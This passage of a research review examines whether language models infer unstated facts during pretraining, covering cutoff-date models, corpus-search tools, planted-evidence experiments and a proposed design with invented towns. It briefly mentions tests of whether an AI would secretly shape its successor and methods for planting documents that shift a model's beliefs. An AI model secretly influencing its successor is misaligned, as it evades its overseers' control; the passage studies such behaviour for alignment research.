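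Imran and colleagues found abduction much less reliable. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, then asked it for its name after a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of them. After one or more replies in German, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without a conversation. It failed to identify the other two, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and Axolotl, which used words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o mini didn't clearly succeed with any of the three.

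In another experiment, the researchers kept both the description and the examples out of the prompt. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds, each using answers with more words that began with vowels. After four rounds, a version that had already learned the description of Axolotl used as many of these words as an ordinary version did after seven. At first it also called itself Axolotl more often, but by the sixth round it did so less often than before the first. The description affected the model's behaviour, but the model didn't reliably identify itself as Axolotl.

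Fine-tuned models can also infer a trait from examples of behaviour. After Gemma was fine-tuned to choose cautious options, it could identify itself as cautious. However, among the experiments on traits, only Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch on web text, and the main documents in that experiment described the behaviour outright. The evidence that models infer an unstated trait comes from fine-tuning and from tiny models trained on artificial data.

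Tice and colleagues came closer to testing induction when they replaced their documents with fiction during midtraining. In one set of stories, they added a kind and steadfast AI to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. A model could learn from these how a good AI behaves in everyday life, but it would have to infer what such a character would do if it could secretly shape its successor. The stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes situations. The models may have failed to infer the character's values, but the stories also contained less information about AI per token, because much of their text was plot and scenery.

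Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories. Fine-tuning on just 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that followed Claude's constitution significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, although the stories did not target the situations in the tests. However, their model was much more capable and had already learned from pretraining what people mean by an honest or principled character, so it may only have had to learn from the stories that an AI can be such a character.

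## Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date

Evidence for a fact is sometimes published before the fact itself. Suppose reviews from April and May contain hints that a restaurant's chef has quit, and the local newspaper reports it in June. A model trained only on text from before June can't have learned it from the newspaper. If it still favours the idea that the chef has left, it probably inferred this from the reviews.

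A cutoff-date model is trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. The cutoff keeps later text out of training, much as the filters remove text in the deletion experiments, and anything discovered since then can be used as a test question. Instructing a modern model to act as if it lived in an earlier year is no substitute, because this doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

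An obscure author may have stated a fact before the cutoff even if its official discovery came later. Many later facts also can't be inferred from earlier text. For example, nothing written by 1930 could have revealed who would win the American presidential election of 1948. A model's failure to anticipate a fact therefore counts against inference only if the earlier text contained enough evidence for it.

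### Discoveries hidden in the literature

The idea that published text can imply discoveries nobody has made is older than language models. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers. One reported that people with Raynaud's, a condition in which the fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and blood vessels that constrict too much. The other reported that fish oil counteracts all three. The two groups did not cite each other, and Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

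Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's by searching databases and reading, so his example doesn't show that a statistical model would have found the connection. A word embedding might well place "Raynaud's" near "fish oil", since both appear with words like "viscosity" and "platelet". But a substance that thickened the blood would appear with the same words, so closeness alone doesn't show whether a substance treats Raynaud's or causes it.

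In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained word2vec on 3.3 million scientific abstracts, giving each word a vector of 200 numbers. They then ranked materials by how similar their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They looked for highly ranked materials that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectricity.

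To test whether such rankings predicted later research, they trained separate embeddings on abstracts from before each of 18 cutoff years between 2001 and 2018. On average, the top 50 new candidates were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. One of the best thermoelectrics now known, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, entered the top five about four years before researchers reported it in 2012.

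This test counts a material as a success if researchers study it, whether or not it works well. Researchers often try close relatives of materials they already know, so the embeddings may partly have predicted what researchers tend to study. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans give some support to this criticism in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% by accounting for which topics were within reach of which scientists.

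Tshitoyan and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on what researchers chose to study. They calculated the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance, for the ten best new candidates from the full set of abstracts. The average was 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics, though the calculations are approximate.

The embeddings therefore seem to have encoded something true about materials that no abstract had stated. The case was favourable, though, because thermoelectric materials tend to belong to the same chemical families, which thousands of papers describe in similar words. The inference resembles learning a general pattern, such as a grammatical rule, more than learning an isolated fact, such as where one person died.

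### A model from 1930

The largest well-documented cutoff-date model is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

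The twin does better on standard tests, partly because many of the questions would make no sense to someone in 1930. Removing these questions roughly halves the gap on tests of knowledge. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Much of the remaining gap may come from poor scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on old text transcribed by conventional software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Garbled text presumably also makes hints harder to combine, so an old corpus may contain the evidence for a discovery in a form that a model can hardly use.

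Levine and colleagues measured how poorly talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, using its loss in bits per byte of text. The loss rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The rise in surprise suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but it is a crude measure. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, tested several models on year-by-year histories. Surprise also rose after 1840 in models without that cutoff, including one whose training data contained the test text. In the 1840 model, the rise began before the cutoff because many of the court chronicles in its corpus end in 1820. Surprise depends on how much text about each period a model was trained on, not just on where its corpus stops.

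The curve also can't show whether a model predicted any particular event. Testing that would require comparing the probability the model assigned to what happened with the probability it assigned to an equally plausible event that didn't happen.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. It had apparently not appeared by September, when Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

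### Text that slips past the cutoff

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some later text evidently got through. Such text can enter the training data when a library misdates a modern document or when an old book has a recent introduction or footnotes.

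Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure such leakage. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text dated between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of this text came from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from the text.

They then asked several cutoff-date models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Under the strict rule, a correct answer needed both the right year and accurate information that was not in the question. The lenient rule required only the information. The table includes GPT-1900, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text written before 1900.

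| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, lenient | Events after cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, pretrained only | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after instruction training | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, after instruction training | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, after instruction training | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

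The low leakage rates are weak evidence that the models contain no information about later events, because the models also failed to recall most of the events their training text should have covered. A model that recalls so little of its corpus would probably also fail to recall most of what had leaked into it. Talkie's strict score rose twelvefold with instruction training, which teaches a model to answer questions, so most of the information needed for the higher score was probably already in the weights.

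Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date serials. A catalogue may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a 1913 cutoff if the series began in 1890. This is a particular problem for research on discovery, because scientists publish many of their discoveries in long-running journals. Even if very little text leaks through, it could include a paper that invalidates a test.

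Modern knowledge can also get in after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's training answers from historical passages, allowing only words from the passage itself and a short list of function words such as "the". Their benchmarks measured the model's knowledge, language skills and leakage, but not whether it could rediscover anything.

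### Reasoning from evidence in the prompt

Hla did try to get his pre-1900 model to rediscover quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. He described physical observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

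One of the model's answers about the photoelectric effect included the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of separate quanta. But the answer did not develop the idea, and most of the model's attempts failed. They contained plausible phrases from old physics but showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related.

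The answer about pulses is less impressive than it sounds, because Newton had already described light as a stream of particles and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length. Einstein's new claim was that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why dim blue light can free electrons when bright red light can't. Luo and colleagues also report that GPT-1900's instruction training used answers written freely by modern language models. If the version that answered the physics questions had the same training, it could have learned some modern physics from those answers.

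Hla put the evidence in the prompt, so he tested whether the model could reason from it. Even a clear success would not have shown whether pretraining had produced the inference. To test whether the weights already contain a conclusion, a researcher has to ask about it without supplying the evidence. Tshitoyan and colleagues came close to this by reading their rankings directly from the trained vectors.

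A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model the size of Hla's, with 3.3 billion weights, may reason too poorly to use evidence in its prompt, yet still assign a slightly higher probability to a true statement about light than to a false one because of what it absorbed in pretraining. A much stronger model may solve the problem from the prompt without having connected the evidence during pretraining. In an intermediate case, a model may recall the scattered facts without being shown them but combine them only as it answers.

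Levine and colleagues' programming test also involves reasoning from the prompt. They showed talkie examples of programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best solution, it was given code that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the prompt contained nearly everything the model needed.

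The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came from far more capable models. In May, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the experiment on simulated orbits, considers this a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions and drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, rather than relying on brute-force search.

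Such results show that a model can reach conclusions that no document states. But the model reached this one by working on a problem that people had already posed, and we can't tell from the proof whether pretraining had brought it any closer to the answer. Mathematics is also a poor place to look for the kind of inference in the restaurant example, which is induction from unreliable hints. A proof, however long, is deduction from axioms, so in a sense a basic textbook already implies every theorem that anyone can prove from the axioms it contains.

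### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of general intelligence based on the same idea. Researchers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cutoff year greatly affects how much of general relativity the model would have to work out itself. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to a local observer, and in 1911 he used it to predict how much the Sun would bend starlight. A complete corpus through 1911 would include both papers, so the model would start with his most important insight. An English-only corpus might omit them because he wrote in German. The test also doesn't separate inference during pretraining from reasoning afterwards, since a model that needed months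 of written reasoning to find the theory would still pass.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that today's language models can't make the kind of abductive leap, from a surprising observation to a new explanation, that led Einstein to his premises. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction.

His case against induction is that there was almost nothing to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, equals inertial mass, which determines how strongly the object resists acceleration. Newton's theory already treated the two as equal. The only known discrepancy with his theory was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they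 named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and no gradient pointing towards curved spacetime. Adding a planet would also have been much simpler than replacing Newton's physics.

This argument is persuasive for pretraining, though it needs some adjustment because a language model predicts text rather than the positions of planets. Physicists before 1911 wrote a good deal about their discontent with Newtonian gravity, such as its reliance on forces that act instantly at a distance, and a model could learn to predict these complaints. But knowing general relativity would have helped it predict very little of what anyone had written, so by the compression argument, training would hardly have rewarded learning the theory.

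The argument is weaker when applied to what models can work out as they answer. Zahavy concedes that a model might notice that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, with its constant speed of light, conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations. It might even have avoided the error that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected a nearly correct equation because they mistakenly thought it contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also concedes that models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease.

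The remaining step is to invent a premise for which no words exist yet. Zahavy attributes Einstein's success to imagined physical experience. Einstein pictured a person in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space, who would feel exactly as if gravity were pulling them down. Language models have no such experience, so Zahavy suggests combining them with simulated worlds where they can act and observe the results.

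Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that some leaps need no physical imagination. For example, Max Planck used mathematics to reach his 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. They also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This was not possible in 1911 because quantum field theory did not yet exist.

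Balani and Panda argue that a system abandons a basic assumption only when being wrong has physical consequences for it, and that a model with fixed weights faces none. Their main historical example is Planck, who in October 1900 found a formula that matched new laboratory measurements and only then looked for assumptions that would justify it. Balani and Panda instead present him as having no dataset to fit and as reacting to an absurd prediction of infinite energy. This weakens their argument, because fitting data played a larger part in his discovery than they allow, which makes it a less clear example of a leap beyond induction.

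*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) is an experimental reply that gave 14 models 259 problems whose stated constraints ruled out the models' usual answer. Several models abandoned that answer and found a correct one. This is a smaller step than Einstein's, because the researchers supplied the constraints, while he had to decide for himself which assumptions to keep.

Laboratory results suggest that models can produce some useful new hypotheses. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that scientists have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's AI system Co-Scientist, and that Zahavy's limit therefore remains in dispute. Like the mathematical proofs, these hypotheses came from a system working on a research question, so they are evidence about reasoning at answer time.

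General relativity is an unusually demanding target for a study of pretraining, because so little of the text written before 1911 depends on it. Findings like Swanson's would be more informative, since earlier papers had stated the separate facts and only the connection was missing. The cutoff could also be more recent. Luo and colleagues describe families of models with a new cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, which researchers built to keep later knowledge out of financial forecasts. The largest has only 4 billion weights, but text from those years needs far less scanning. Researchers could also check whether a finding becomes more probable from one year's model to the next as hints accumulate before its publication.

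## How to test for inference in a full-scale pretraining run

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date is meant to keep the answer out of its corpus, but some later text gets in anyway. To test a model trained on the present-day web, researchers would have to find a fact the model can state correctly, then show that its corpus implies the fact but no document states it. This is very hard with real facts, but much easier if researchers invent the facts and plant the evidence in the corpus themselves.

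### Searching for a statement

Suppose a model says that a restaurant's chef has quit, and researchers want to know whether any page in its training corpus reported this. They can't check for most leading models, because developers rarely publish their corpora. For *LECAT*, a study of how models learn facts about categories, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) chose the Pythia and OLMo 3 families because few others come with public training data, several sizes and intermediate snapshots.

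When a corpus is open, the fastest tools search it for exact phrases. Infini-gram, a search engine for huge corpora, sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person finds a name in a phone book, and about 42 halvings are enough to search 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used this method to build *OLMoTrace*, which finds the longest stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, in about 4.5 seconds on average. They warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, which let them make 46 terabytes of mostly web text searchable.

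These tools are good for confirming that the training data contains a statement. Xu and colleagues found that web crawls contained up to 40% of the entries they checked from SQuAD, a reading benchmark. But exact search is much worse for ruling a statement out. A search for "the chef has quit" would miss "Moreau hung up her apron in May", a report in a French newspaper, and a staff table with "vacant" beside "head chef".

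Even small changes in wording make it harder to trace text to its source or remove every copy from a corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. The new names broke the matches into short fragments that many files shared, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer passages. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) removed 1,000 sequences from a training corpus, but the resulting model still completed 74% of them word for word, presumably because near-copies remained.

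Translations may be less of a problem than they seem, at least for small models. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted 2,048 invented facts at 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages, then estimated how much each exposure improved accuracy. In a model with 360 million weights, an exposure in Arabic or English improved accuracy in the other language, on average, only 0.9% as much as an exposure in that other language did. At 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%, so 100 documents in the other language helped about as much as six in the language being tested.

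The barrier to carrying facts between languages seems to come largely from the tokens. When researchers trained a model on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, almost nothing carried over from one copy to the other. Facts may therefore carry over more easily between languages that share an alphabet and many names. Ruis and colleagues found Spanish and Portuguese passages that contained answers to English questions, so a thorough search for documents that state the answer still has to cover other languages.

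### Following an entity through training

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) addressed part of the wording problem by labelling each passage of English Wikipedia with the people, places and organisations it mentions. The labels come from Wikipedia's own links and from software that identifies names and works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. A search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, then finds passages that call it only "Buffalo" or "the team", and leaves out passages about the city of Buffalo. As searches returned more passages, at least 97% of LMEnt's results were still relevant, while the share for string searches fell as low as 27%.

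The researchers then trained 12 models with up to a billion weights on this text, saving about 4,000 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) in all. They can look up which training steps included a given entity and compare the model before and after those steps. If the chef's departure became more probable only after a passage that reported it, the model probably learned it directly from that passage. If the probability rose gradually as hints accumulated, with no such passage, that would be much stronger evidence of inference.

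LMEnt is better suited to tracing learning than to finding a natural case of inference. Its 3.6 billion tokens are about 0.09% of the number used to train OLMo 2, and its models correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions in a broad test of facts. Wikipedia is also written to state facts outright, so it probably leaves fewer of them implied than restaurant reviews do. And because LMEnt labels entities rather than latent variables, it could collect every passage about a restaurant, but someone would still have to read them to decide whether any implied that the chef had left.

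### Answers that are hard to check or draw out

Researchers need to know the right answer to grade a model's, and they usually get it from text that could also be in the corpus. They can check where a famous scientist died because many people have written about it. If nobody recorded why a restaurant got worse, they can't tell a correct inference from a plausible guess. Private records, such as the restaurant's payroll, could solve this, but only for the few latents that someone has measured and kept off the web.

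A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, since a model can learn a fact and still fail to state it. A test should therefore ask for an answer and also compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may give correct solutions to a problem a higher probability than incorrect ones, even when it can't produce a correct one.

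Retraining without the suspected evidence would help, but it takes a lot of compute at scale. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed 15 days on eight H100 chips to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. They estimate that training a model with 7 billion weights on proportionally more text would take several weeks on 128 H100s. To test how a finished assistant behaves, developers also have to repeat its post-training after every change to the corpus.

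Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested a substitute for that last step that takes less compute. They trained a pretrained model on planted documents, calculated how its weights had changed, and added that change to the finished assistant. Training the assistant directly on the documents made it more inclined to believe in unrelated fictions than adding the weight change did. The directly trained assistant gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% for the assistant with the added weight change and 3% for the original. But the method adds documents after pretraining has finished, so it can't show what a model infers when the same documents are scattered through the whole run.

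### Planted evidence

If researchers invent a fact and add the related documents to the corpus, they know the right answer and exactly what evidence the corpus contains. They can also randomize how many documents each fact gets. This avoids much of the difficulty of using natural facts, because any difference in results between facts with many documents and facts with none must come from the documents or from chance.

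Bordt and Pawelczyk show how to make such tests affordable by running ten experiments in a single training run. They reasoned that a model already learns many unrelated things from its corpus at once. The experiments covered topics such as privacy, mathematics and invented knowledge, and altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. The model performed almost the same as one trained in the same way without the experiments. Its final loss was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088, and its accuracy on unrelated test questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5%.

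One experiment could still affect the result of another. To check, the researchers briefly continued training a partly trained model on the data from one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects. The same check did detect links between ordinary benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

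Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment on invented knowledge suggests how much text a small model needs. They took four passages about invented subjects and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm adjusted the number of paraphrases it added based on how well the model was learning. By the end, the model had trained on 26 million tokens of this text and answered 25% of the questions about it correctly. That is about 6.5 million tokens per passage for facts that were stated outright. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that natural text may be more informative than their paraphrases.

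### Planted facts that no document states

Few studies have planted evidence for a fact without stating the fact itself. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) came close by including questions whose answers followed from an invented passage without appearing in it. But each question depended on only one passage, so a model didn't have to combine documents.

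In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, including text they had planted. Some of this text was conversations between people playing assigned characters under randomly chosen usernames. The researchers included these conversations because, in their initial experiments, even small models trained on such chats leaked the assigned characters. The models could have inferred the characters from many remarks, but people playing a character often mention its details directly, so a model could also have learned some of them from a single line.

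Mun and colleagues planted two invented generalisations, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast, in a corpus of children's stories. In one version, the stories described individual valins as poor but never stated that valins in general are poor. A model trained on this version passed 45% of the tests, compared with 47% for one trained on a corpus that repeated the rule and 51% for one trained on a mix of several kinds of evidence. The tests measured how the probability of "poor" changed with context, for example between ordinary valins and valins in circumstances that made poverty less likely. They didn't measure how strongly the model had learned the general rule, so the similar scores are weak evidence that it inferred the rule from examples.

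The study closest to a direct test is *Latent Taxonomies*, by Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026). They invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, like dogs and cats under animals and roses and tulips under plants. Things closer together in the tree shared more properties. The training text stated the properties in ordinary sentences but never mentioned the tree. They mixed this text with the usual training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 models and continued pretraining the models on the mixture.

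The researchers then tested whether the models extended a new property to close relatives in the tree. When the text gave a property to only one member of a pair, the models assigned it a higher probability for the other member than they assigned to properties of more distant relatives. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the tree. Grouping the activations for the eight names by similarity recovered the whole tree in an OLMo model with a billion weights, but not in the same model before it had trained on the planted text. The models had therefore encoded the tree, and their predictions depended on the evidence for it. The study didn't test whether the models could state which things belonged together.

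This is good evidence that a model can learn unstated structure through next-word prediction while it continues to train on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that a model can do so from scattered hints, because one training sequence listed all the facts for a level of the tree, so a model could see two things with the same property side by side. These lists appeared in every step for 5,000 steps and contained no errors. When they stopped, the models gradually lost the tree structure.

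The effect was also weaker in larger models given the same amount of planted text. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the individual facts so quickly that they need the tree less. Hidden-city inference, by contrast, seemed to improve with scale, so results from one model size may not carry over to another.

### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration that nobody has run. It would add hints about unstated facts to a 210-billion-token pretraining run like Bordt and Pawelczyk's, with the hints for each fact spread across separate documents.

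The researchers invent towns, and each town's latent variable is the trade that most of its people work in. There are 20 possible trades, such as fishing, glassmaking and salt mining. A set has 40 towns, two for each trade, so a model that always answers "fishing" gets two right. The researchers make four such sets, with 10 documents per town in the first, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and 10,000 in the fourth.

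Each document mentions its town and contains one hint of a trade, such as gulls on the roofs or the heat of a kiln. The hint fits the town's real trade in 15% of the town's documents. In the rest it fits one of the other 19 trades, chosen at random, so each wrong trade accounts for about 4.5% of the hints. A single document is therefore very little evidence of the town's trade, but in a large enough collection the right trade is clearly the most common.

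The hints are so noisy that even a perfect reader would often fail at the lowest dose. Someone who counted the hints for each town and chose the most common trade would get about 12 of 40 right from 10 documents per town, about 38 from 100, and practically all of them from 1,000. A model that gets 10 right is therefore close to a perfect reader's score at the lowest dose but far below it at the highest.

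A language model writes the documents in varied formats, such as letters, court reports, recipes and advertisements. The formats vary because *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models learned invented facts better from diverse documents than from structured lists. The writing model receives the town's name and the hint but not the trade, so it can't give the trade away by accident. A filter then removes any document that names a trade. As in Wei and colleagues' models, no training sequence contains more than one planted document, which prevents the model from comparing hints side by side. The documents are spread evenly over the run because models can forget what they learn early.

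Two further groups of towns serve as controls, with the same doses:

- For the shuffled towns, the researchers exchange documents at random and change the names to match. Each town ends up with hints of all 20 trades in roughly equal numbers, so its documents no longer point to the trade on the answer sheet.
- For the stated towns, every document also includes a sentence that names the trade.

This makes 480 towns and about 1.3 million documents. At 200 tokens each, the documents total about 267 million tokens, or 0.13% of the corpus. That is less than a tenth of what Bordt and Pawelczyk altered.

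After training, the researchers test the model in three ways, without planted documents in the prompt or any written reasoning:

- For encoding, they fit a probe to the names of real towns known for one of the 20 trades, then apply it to the invented names. The probe has never been fitted to an invented town, so it can't have memorised the answers.
- For use, they compare the probabilities of 20 endings to a sentence such as "The strike in Velmark left the country short of", choosing endings that never served as hints.
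- For statement, they ask what most people in the town do for a living, and record both the model's answer and the probability it gives each trade.

A second run with the trades reassigned would strengthen the test of use, since the model's endings should change with the evidence.

### What the scores would mean

A model that guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of being right about each town, so it should get two of 40 on average. If its guesses are independent, the probability of getting at least eight right is

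$$\sum_{k=8}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{40-k} \approx 0.0007,$$

or about 7 in 10,000. With four doses, the chance that at least one set reaches eight by luck is still only about 28 in 10,000.

This threshold could miss a weak effect. A model with a 30% chance of being right about each town would get at least eight right about 94% of the time, but one with a 10% chance would do so only 4% of the time. The probabilities the model gives to each trade are a more sensitive measure, because they could show that the right trade had moved from tenth place to third in most towns, even if it rarely came first.

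| Stated towns | Towns with hints | Shuffled towns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High, rising with dose | About 2 of 40 | The model combined the hints |
| High | About 2 of 40 | About 2 of 40 | The model learned stated trades but did not infer unstated ones |
| About 2 of 40 | About 2 of 40 | About 2 of 40 | The doses were too small, or the questions failed to draw out what the model knew |
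| High | High | High | Something other than the hints gives away the answers |

The stated towns are an important control because they show whether the model can learn a trade when it doesn't have to infer it. At the highest dose, each town has about 2 million tokens of text, less than a third of what Bordt and Pawelczyk used for each passage. A small model might fail to learn even a stated trade from that, and its failure on the hints would then not be evidence about its ability to infer.

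Differences between the scores on the three tests would show more precisely where the inference occurs. If the probe succeeded but the other two tests gave chance results, that would mean the model had encoded the trades but did not use them in the sentences tested. If the model did well on sentence endings but poorly on direct answers, it would match the pattern of the hidden-city models. Different measures can also show different changes in the same model. When Nutter and colleagues' models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, invented things scored higher as real in the sentence completions, while the main change in the probes was that real things scored lower.

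A high score wouldn't show how the model reached its answers. It may simply have learned to associate "Velmark" with "gulls", and "gulls" with "fishing", much as word embeddings place months near seasonal words. Training word embeddings on the same corpus would show how much of the score co-occurrence alone could explain. The model might also store the hints during pretraining and combine them only when asked. Testing the checkpoints would show when the right answer appeared, but wouldn't by itself show whether the model combined the hints during pretraining or only when asked.

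### From planted latents to natural ones

Success would show that pretraining can produce this kind of inference amid billions of unrelated documents, but not how often it happens with natural latents. Those differ from the planted ones in ways that mostly make them harder to infer. Each planted document uses the town's name and contains an independently chosen hint, whereas real reviewers copy one another, share the same prejudices and refer to the same place in different ways. LMEnt's models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, so vague references probably provide weaker evidence.

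The model also already has concepts of the planted trades, so a success wouldn't show that it can build a new concept from hints. Researchers could replace the 20 trades with invented ones, but they would then have to teach the model what those trades involve without stating the answers.

Using generated text may itself distort the result. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B rated planted documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but that training on them still changed its beliefs. A model might treat such documents as a separate body of text, which could make their shared structure easier to find than if the same hints were in genuine web pages. It could also make the model less likely to connect the documents with what it has learned about real towns.

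It is also unclear how the results would change with a larger corpus or model. Wei and colleagues found that how well a model memorises a text depends on how common the text is relative to the whole corpus. The same 1.3 million documents would be about 70 times rarer in a run of 15 trillion tokens than in the run described here. A larger model might make better use of each document, or, as Sobotka and colleagues suspect, it might memorise them separately.

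## What the answer means for predicting and limiting what models know

Nobody has run the experiment with invented towns, but anyone who predicts a model's knowledge from its training data already assumes something about the result. The simplest way to predict this is to assume that a model knows a fact if enough documents state it. If that is right, a developer can keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting the pages that report it. If models also infer facts from hints, a model may know facts that few or no documents state, and it may still learn the dangerous fact after those pages are deleted.

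### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence for this prediction in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

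People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarer questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model on web text, and another on the same text with the relevant documents removed for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

They also found that when fewer than five documents named both the subject and the answer, the number of documents naming the subject no longer predicted whether models answered correctly. If models often pieced facts together from scattered text about a subject, more of that text should have helped. The result is evidence against such inference for isolated trivia, at least in models from 2022.

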